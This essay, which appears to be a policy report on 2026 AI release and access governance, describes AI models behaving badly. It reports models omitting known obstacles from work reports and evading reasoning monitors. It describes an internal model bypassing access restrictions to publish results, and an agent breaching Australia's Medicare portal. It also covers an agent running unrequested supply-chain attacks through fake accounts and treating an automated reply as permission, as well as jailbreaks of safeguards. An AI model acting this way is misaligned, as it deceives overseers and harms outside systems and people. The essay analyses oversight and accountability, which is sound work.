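OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and that it had cut off their internet access before resuming.

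The new model came with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main safety findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. But when reporting on their work, they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

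OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its work. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure of such reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra was. Outsiders cannot tell from the findings that thezvi quotes whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted more of it, because those findings compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra and leave out the cancelled one.

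OpenAI usually describes its safety tests in system cards for major launches, which helps to explain the gap, since a cancelled model has no launch. It could still publish the results, as it publishes tests of the same kind for other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated nine days after the cancellation, has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

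| What an outsider can check | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Users saw it for several days, and saved conversations remain | Nothing, because the model never reached users |
| Test results | OpenAI's description, without scores | An executive's description, without scores |
| Who decided | Nobody named | Jain explained the decision, but press accounts do not say who made it |
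| Whether OpenAI solved the problem | Users could compare the restored version with the update | Only the behaviour of GPT-6.2 Astra, with no public version of GPT-6.1 Astra to compare |

Outsiders can therefore verify much more about the failure with GPT-4o than about the apparent success with GPT-6.1 Astra. Users saw GPT-4o become sycophantic, and OpenAI's review had to fit what they had seen. Outsiders have no similar evidence against which to check its account of GPT-6.1 Astra. That is no reason to think the account is false, and a company has little obvious reason to invent deceptive behaviour in its own flagship product.

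### Whether the cancellation was publicity

A sceptic could still argue that the cancellation served OpenAI as publicity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower AI development earlier that month, and the press kept reporting incidents in which OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' systems. Cancelling the launch made the company look careful when it badly needed to. It may also have supported the case that OpenAI could govern itself, at a time when Florida's attorney general was already asking a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

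If OpenAI had only wanted good press, it could have chosen something less disruptive than cancelling the GPT-6.1 Astra release. The cancellation meant giving up a planned product launch just before its annual developer conference, during fierce competition with Anthropic. OpenAI also had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the last one, which was unlikely to attract business customers.

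The reply is persuasive up to a point, but OpenAI gave up fairly little. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived two and a half to seven weeks after the launch OpenAI had planned for October, depending on the intended day. It was hardly a weaker product, since thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it was the company's first public release to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. OpenAI might also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back for purely commercial reasons, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product.

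Outsiders would learn more about OpenAI's standards from the count of challenged and changed decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose than from the company's motive in one case. Currently, the public hears about a cancellation if the company announces it, and about an overruled objection mainly if the launch goes visibly wrong, as it did with GPT-4o.

### Internal use before any release decision

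A release gate controls only what reaches users. OpenAI had to keep running GPT-6.1 Astra to find out that it was deceptive, and staff can use a model for months before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

OpenAI had already described one such case on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It involved an unreleased model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff were using the model on a limited, monitored basis when it began to act in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way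 round. In one case it got past restrictions on external access and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already copied the idea, so the model had affected people outside the company without being released.

OpenAI suspended internal access and built new tests from the failures. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

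OpenAI checked these safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This procedure is sensible, and OpenAI deserves some credit for describing it. But OpenAI did not state how many tasks it reran, what share of the actions the monitor caught, how long the suspension lasted or who ended it. It also noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action twice, so a rerun in which the model doesn't repeat the action is weak evidence that a safeguard works. The severity ratings are also debatable, and an outside assessor might have rated two of the "low-severity" cases differently. In one, the model made unsuccessful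 attempts to enter computing resources that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

### The Medicare portal and the delay in disclosure

The next case affected a foreign government that, unlike the long-horizon model's users, did not know a test was taking place. In June 2026, while researching medical spending, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model gained unauthorised access to an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said that this happened during an evaluation and that it found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

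Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Services Australia, listed in the table, is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
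| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*).

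OpenAI failed in different ways during the first 54 days and the next 29. At first it did not know what its agent had done, and it found out only when it searched old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an incident that METR later investigated. From mid-August it knew, but for 29 days it did not tell Services Australia, which was running a portal with a weakness that someone else could have used. Only people at OpenAI were in a position to warn the agency.

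OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 in the morning to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it was easy to miss, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from that inbox to the prime minister's office. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce the news before they were ready, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to say nothing without mutual agreement. Private notification does not guarantee that the public will find out, because a government may want to control the timing of disclosure as much as the developer does.

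Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Kwon as saying that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. Waiting is reasonable before a public statement, but wanting more facts is a poor reason to leave the owner of a vulnerable system uninformed. Kwon conceded that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

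According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and monitor training more closely. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The hearing came close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum with some power questioned an executive in person. The government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

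In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed an earlier incident only after Reuters revealed it. A group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but this does not fully address the allegation, which was about executives. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI accepted that it needed to disclose more, but added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment.

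### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues try to supply part of that standard. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. They include models also sold to the public, because a model that helps to train its successor can do the same damage whether or not customers can use it.

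Their full list has more than a dozen questions. Some are quite specific, such as whether a model usually works without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and whether the developer has tested if the model can fool its monitors. For companies that object to the burden, they pick out four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
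- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process for its most advanced models a human expert reviews, and how.

OpenAI's July account partly covers the first and third of these for one model. It does not cover the last, which may be the most revealing because it would show how much people still check the work that shapes the next model.

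Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in each system card because internal use has no launch date to prompt a report. Their split between public summaries and private reports seems a fair compromise because publishing a full description of the monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid it. Some laws already require developers to tell regulators about risks from internal use, but leave open much of what they should disclose.

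The proposal would have done less for Australia. The Medicare agent was itself under evaluation, so it arguably falls outside a definition based on privileged tasks. A report every 90 days would also have been too slow, because OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia and now regards that as far too long. Charnock and colleagues see value in disclosing recent incidents, but a periodic report is meant to show whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The owner of a vulnerable system needs a warning within hours or days, whatever kind of model was involved.

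Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure duties could also backfire if developers avoid looking closely at their own practices for fear of having to publish what they find. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access by searching its old records, and the search led to a public apology and a government investigation, so another company might decide it is safer not to search. Penalising late reporting much more heavily than the incident itself, and requiring developers to keep and review their agents' logs, could reduce this risk.

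Outsiders may also be unable to verify the reports. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written statement can be held against them if the facts emerge later. Their argument depends on someone outside the company having the facts. Once it knew where to look, Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account with its own server logs. But when a model misbehaves entirely within the developer's own systems, the developer usually holds the only logs.

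## Claude Mythos Preview and a developer's choice of who gets access

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for general release can still offer it to users it selects. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to sell to the public, and Project Glasswing, a programme that let chosen organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws. In September, OpenAI instead prepared GPT-6 Astra for general use but limited access to the model's strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

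In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it limited access because AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible first.

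Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's account of the flaws. The examples it described in detail already had patches, so experts could examine them. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the details so that anyone could later confirm that Anthropic had them in April. But no one can tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious, and the total of "thousands" was Anthropic's own count.

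### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It expected partners to scan their code for flaws, secure their devices and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

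Open-source maintainers could apply for access through an existing programme. Most other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved professionals, but in July Anthropic still limited it to the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. A company that failed to get Mythos Preview could apply to that program, use the public models with their standard safeguards, or keep requesting access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

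Anthropic explained its choices more fully on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are sensible, since fixing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But Anthropic did not publish a list of the new partners or its estimates, so a water company that was left out could not compare its case with that of one that was accepted.

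SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. If the report is correct, they got it about two months after the American technology companies. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government and others before the expansion.

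In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a formal application system that also covers Mythos models, and moved the Glasswing members into the system's highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
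| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove who they are and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An established researcher may find the process easy. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, reports that under the earlier version of the programme, Claude's safeguards blocked its author one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon.

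Refused applicants can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. The published rules include no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. The company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Unauthorised access on the first day

According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had got around the original limits and been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. Its members belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

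The group probably needed more than a guess to get in. Fortune (2026) reported that it got access partly because one member was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

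The group may have done no harm, but the episode showed that Anthropic's control over access depended on the security of every vendor with a connection to the model. The group had also used the model regularly for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement refers to a report, which suggests that its monitoring may have missed them. Anthropic could still close the route the group had used, because it hosted the model.

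### What the simulated attacks show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied the main outside evidence for Anthropic's claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete challenges at this level before April 2025. These challenges test skills separately, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

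Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three successes to six could be luck. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

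Even a 30% success rate would be useful to a criminal. Someone who could repeat the attack freely would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

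AISI confirmed that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks by itself once it had a way in. This is good evidence that an unrestricted release would have been risky. But the case for restricting access also depends on what attackers could get elsewhere and whether safeguards could have made a general release acceptable, neither of which the test addressed.

Within weeks, OpenAI had a model of roughly similar strength. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in that comparison. There were too few attempts to tell which model was better at attacks. OpenAI offered a guarded version of GPT-5.5 and gave vetted defenders one with fewer restrictions, so a company could sell a model of roughly this strength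 without giving every customer its full hacking ability.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the research part of this network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

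This partly answers the question AISI left open in April, but the network still had no security staff to respond to an attack. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which OpenAI relies on to offer such models to the public.

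### OpenAI's vetted access and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's plans to vet users predated Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing. In December 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI was preparing a system to give known partners access to its latest models for security work. *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement, says that the resulting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and grew to cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify their identity automatically. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for higher tiers.

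This was much broader than Glasswing, but AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI soon tightened it, restricting its cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April. AppSec Santa also quotes a TechCrunch headline that began "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos".

OpenAI's next major decision concerned a more capable model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on severe risks. It was the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can do either of two things without human help:

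- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working exploits for them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, and planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not say in the announcement how it chose the testers.

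For ordinary users, OpenAI's decision depends on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, a large improvement over 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, so OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the rest. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk.

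Anthropic's April decision had a different weak point. The public had no version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak, but anyone who got past the access controls reached a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. By November the two companies' methods had become similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model of that name is the same underlying system as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards in risky areas.

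### Attacks that nobody requested

Vetting users does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In the AISI simulations mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in a component that other programs use, so that it spreads to everyone who installs those programs. It did so in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

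Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra carried out the attacks after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The model chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code. It sent harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts to win the reviewer's trust, and the reviewer approved the malicious code.

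Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The comparison with the older models is more informative than the 29.2% rate itself. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and Astra may have recognised the simulation, so the rate does not estimate how often Astra would do this for a customer.

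It also conflicts with OpenAI's account of Astra as its most aligned model. OpenAI set up "honeypots", tempting opportunities to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable independent findings, although the company's system card described them.

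Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI based its honeypots on the July attack on Hugging Face, and a model may improve on failures its developer already knows about while getting worse elsewhere. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A customer who read only the launch announcement would have missed this caveat and AISI's findings.

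The problem matters for gating because approved users get weaker safeguards. AISI's test may therefore be closer to their situation than to an ordinary customer's, though approved users keep some protections. A trustworthy user can also lose control of a model, and few organisations would pass vetting more easily than AISI. During a separate exercise covering seven models, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off their cyber classifiers. It later disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and examined why Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

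### Time for defenders and power for developers

Supporters of restricting access argue that it gives defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models may have needed less time, since AISI found in July that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equivalent that anyone could download would have become available between August and November 2026.

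A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. But Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was now easier than the human work of verifying, reporting and patching them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times Glasswing's membership.

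Gating also makes misuse easier to trace. Anthropic knows who its approved users are, limits their number in the higher tiers and keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. An investigator can therefore connect a suspicious request with a named organisation. But some customers are exempt from data retention, and the Discord group would not have appeared on any list of approved users.

The objection is that developers also decide who gets better protection. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing at its launch as limited to "a few major technology companies". Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that Anthropic had not admitted. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes the writer Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting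 them. If Breunig is right, free credits add to the advantage of early access, and other organisations cannot make up the difference by hiring good staff.

Axios argues that selective access suits the developers commercially, because they can limit dangerous abilities while still charging for them. Customers also use their approval as a selling point. Elisity, a security company, advertised itself as the first vendor in its niche to announce that it had joined Anthropic's verification programme.

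The evidence that Anthropic profits from scarcity is mixed. It gave up general sales of its strongest model in April and paid for much of its partners' early use. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview, which would be surprising if Anthropic were trying to keep the price up. Anthropic could still benefit indirectly, through publicity and close relationships with large customers.

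Anthropic has also reduced the number of people who need direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer can receive a suggested patch or a security alert from the model without being able to prompt it for an attack. This seems a good compromise for a hospital that wants safer software, but it is much less useful to an independent researcher who wants to investigate an unusual flaw or check what the model can do.

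The complaint about unpublished criteria was strongest between April and October. Anthropic now tells applicants what evidence to provide, though it warns that meeting the description does not guarantee approval. There is still no outside body that can hear a refused applicant's complaint and overrule the company. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might be best placed to do this kind of work in the long term.

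So far, the US government is the main outside participant in Anthropic's decisions about access, and it helps review every application for Specialized Access. It brings knowledge of national security that a company may lack, but its involvement does not make the process neutral between countries. A European electricity company that wants Specialized Access to test its grid depends on the judgement of an American developer and the American government. In June, export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, even for customers it had approved.

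## Claude Fable 5 and its withdrawal on government orders

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It built Fable 5 for the general public, with much stronger safeguards against hacking, and reserved Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic cut off all its customers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, describes the ban as the government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

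Outsiders rarely stop a release against the developer's wishes. When they do, their reasons need as much scrutiny as the developer's.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic described part of the events in two posts. Much of the rest comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources. Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
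|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
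| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access too, which nationality checks could have prevented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need such checks.

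Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. The organisations approved on 26 June operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government was apparently more willing to let selected users have a model with weak safeguards than to let the public have one with strong safeguards.

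### Amazon as investor, distributor and tester

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, Amazon Web Services. In June, Amazon researchers also tested Fable 5 and found prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

As an investor and distributor, Amazon stood to lose money from a withdrawal, which makes its warning more credible than a rival's would have been. It also had a reason to speak up, because companies and government agencies rely on its cloud and might blame it for an attack that used a product it sold. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening or Friday morning, but does not name them or describe what they found. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street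 Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

Amazon provided roughly the outside check that is missing when a developer is the only seller of its model. But its power was limited. It could presumably have stopped selling Fable 5 on its own cloud, while the government could stop all sales at once, including Anthropic's direct sales and those through Google and Microsoft.

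Amazon was also less open than Anthropic about its part in the affair. It told reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model, though Anthropic later named Amazon's researchers as the source of the report. Amazon's statement does not make clear whether it warned Anthropic before calling officials. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the developer first, so that the developer can fix it before others hear of it. If Amazon skipped this step, officials may have heard an alarming account without Anthropic's reply. An earlier warning to Anthropic would strengthen the complaint that Anthropic reacted too slowly.

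### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic made its case on the night of the order, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and added detail when the controls ended. The government's case comes mainly from unnamed officials and people who know their thinking.

| Disputed point | Anthropic | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | It revealed a few minor flaws that weaker models can also find | It was a national security threat, reported by a credible partner |
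| What Anthropic knew | It had received only verbal evidence, and the order gave no specific details | Officials had talked to the company for hours before the order |
| How Anthropic responded | It explained why the finding was minor | It dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the problem or paused access |
| Whether the order was justified | No, because the same standard would halt every company's new releases | Yes, and Anthropic could have avoided it by acting sooner |

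To support its technical argument, Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Anthropic said every model it tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

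The officials mostly objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and was overconfident. A senior official said the company's response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic countered that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

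Both sides could be right, since a company can be dismissive about a problem that really is minor. A developer's attitude matters because officials need to know how quickly the developer would fix something worse. But attitude does not change what a model can do, and it seems a weak reason to cut off every foreign user.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, gave the best outside reading of Amazon's report. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tried their technique on publicly catalogued flaws and on flaws they had planted in code themselves. They reported no new vulnerabilities in real software. She called the government's response a "misread" of the research and said that defenders need to use AI models in exactly this way. Anthropic gave her the report, so she was not a reviewer chosen by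 both sides, but she had relevant expertise and described the tests in some detail.

As she describes them, the tests used known and planted flaws, so they cannot establish whether the same prompts would have led Fable 5 to serious flaws that nobody had found before. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in the report, but not that Fable 5 would have gone no further. Finding that out required trying the technique on harder targets. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government for two weeks and concluded that the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but this is Anthropic's own summary of that work.

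Anthropic's warning about other companies' releases is fairly persuasive. CNAS notes that the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, so it is usually much worse than a narrow one. GPT-5.5 was still available in June. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This is a coherent reason to be stricter with Fable 5. It also makes the missing test on harder targets more important, because the danger lay in what Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 could not.

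Fable 5's safeguards had known weaknesses before Amazon tested them. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported at launch that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had acknowledged that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It relied on several layers of defence, including monitoring and 30 days of data retention, to catch people who got past one of them.

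### The new classifier and its false alarms

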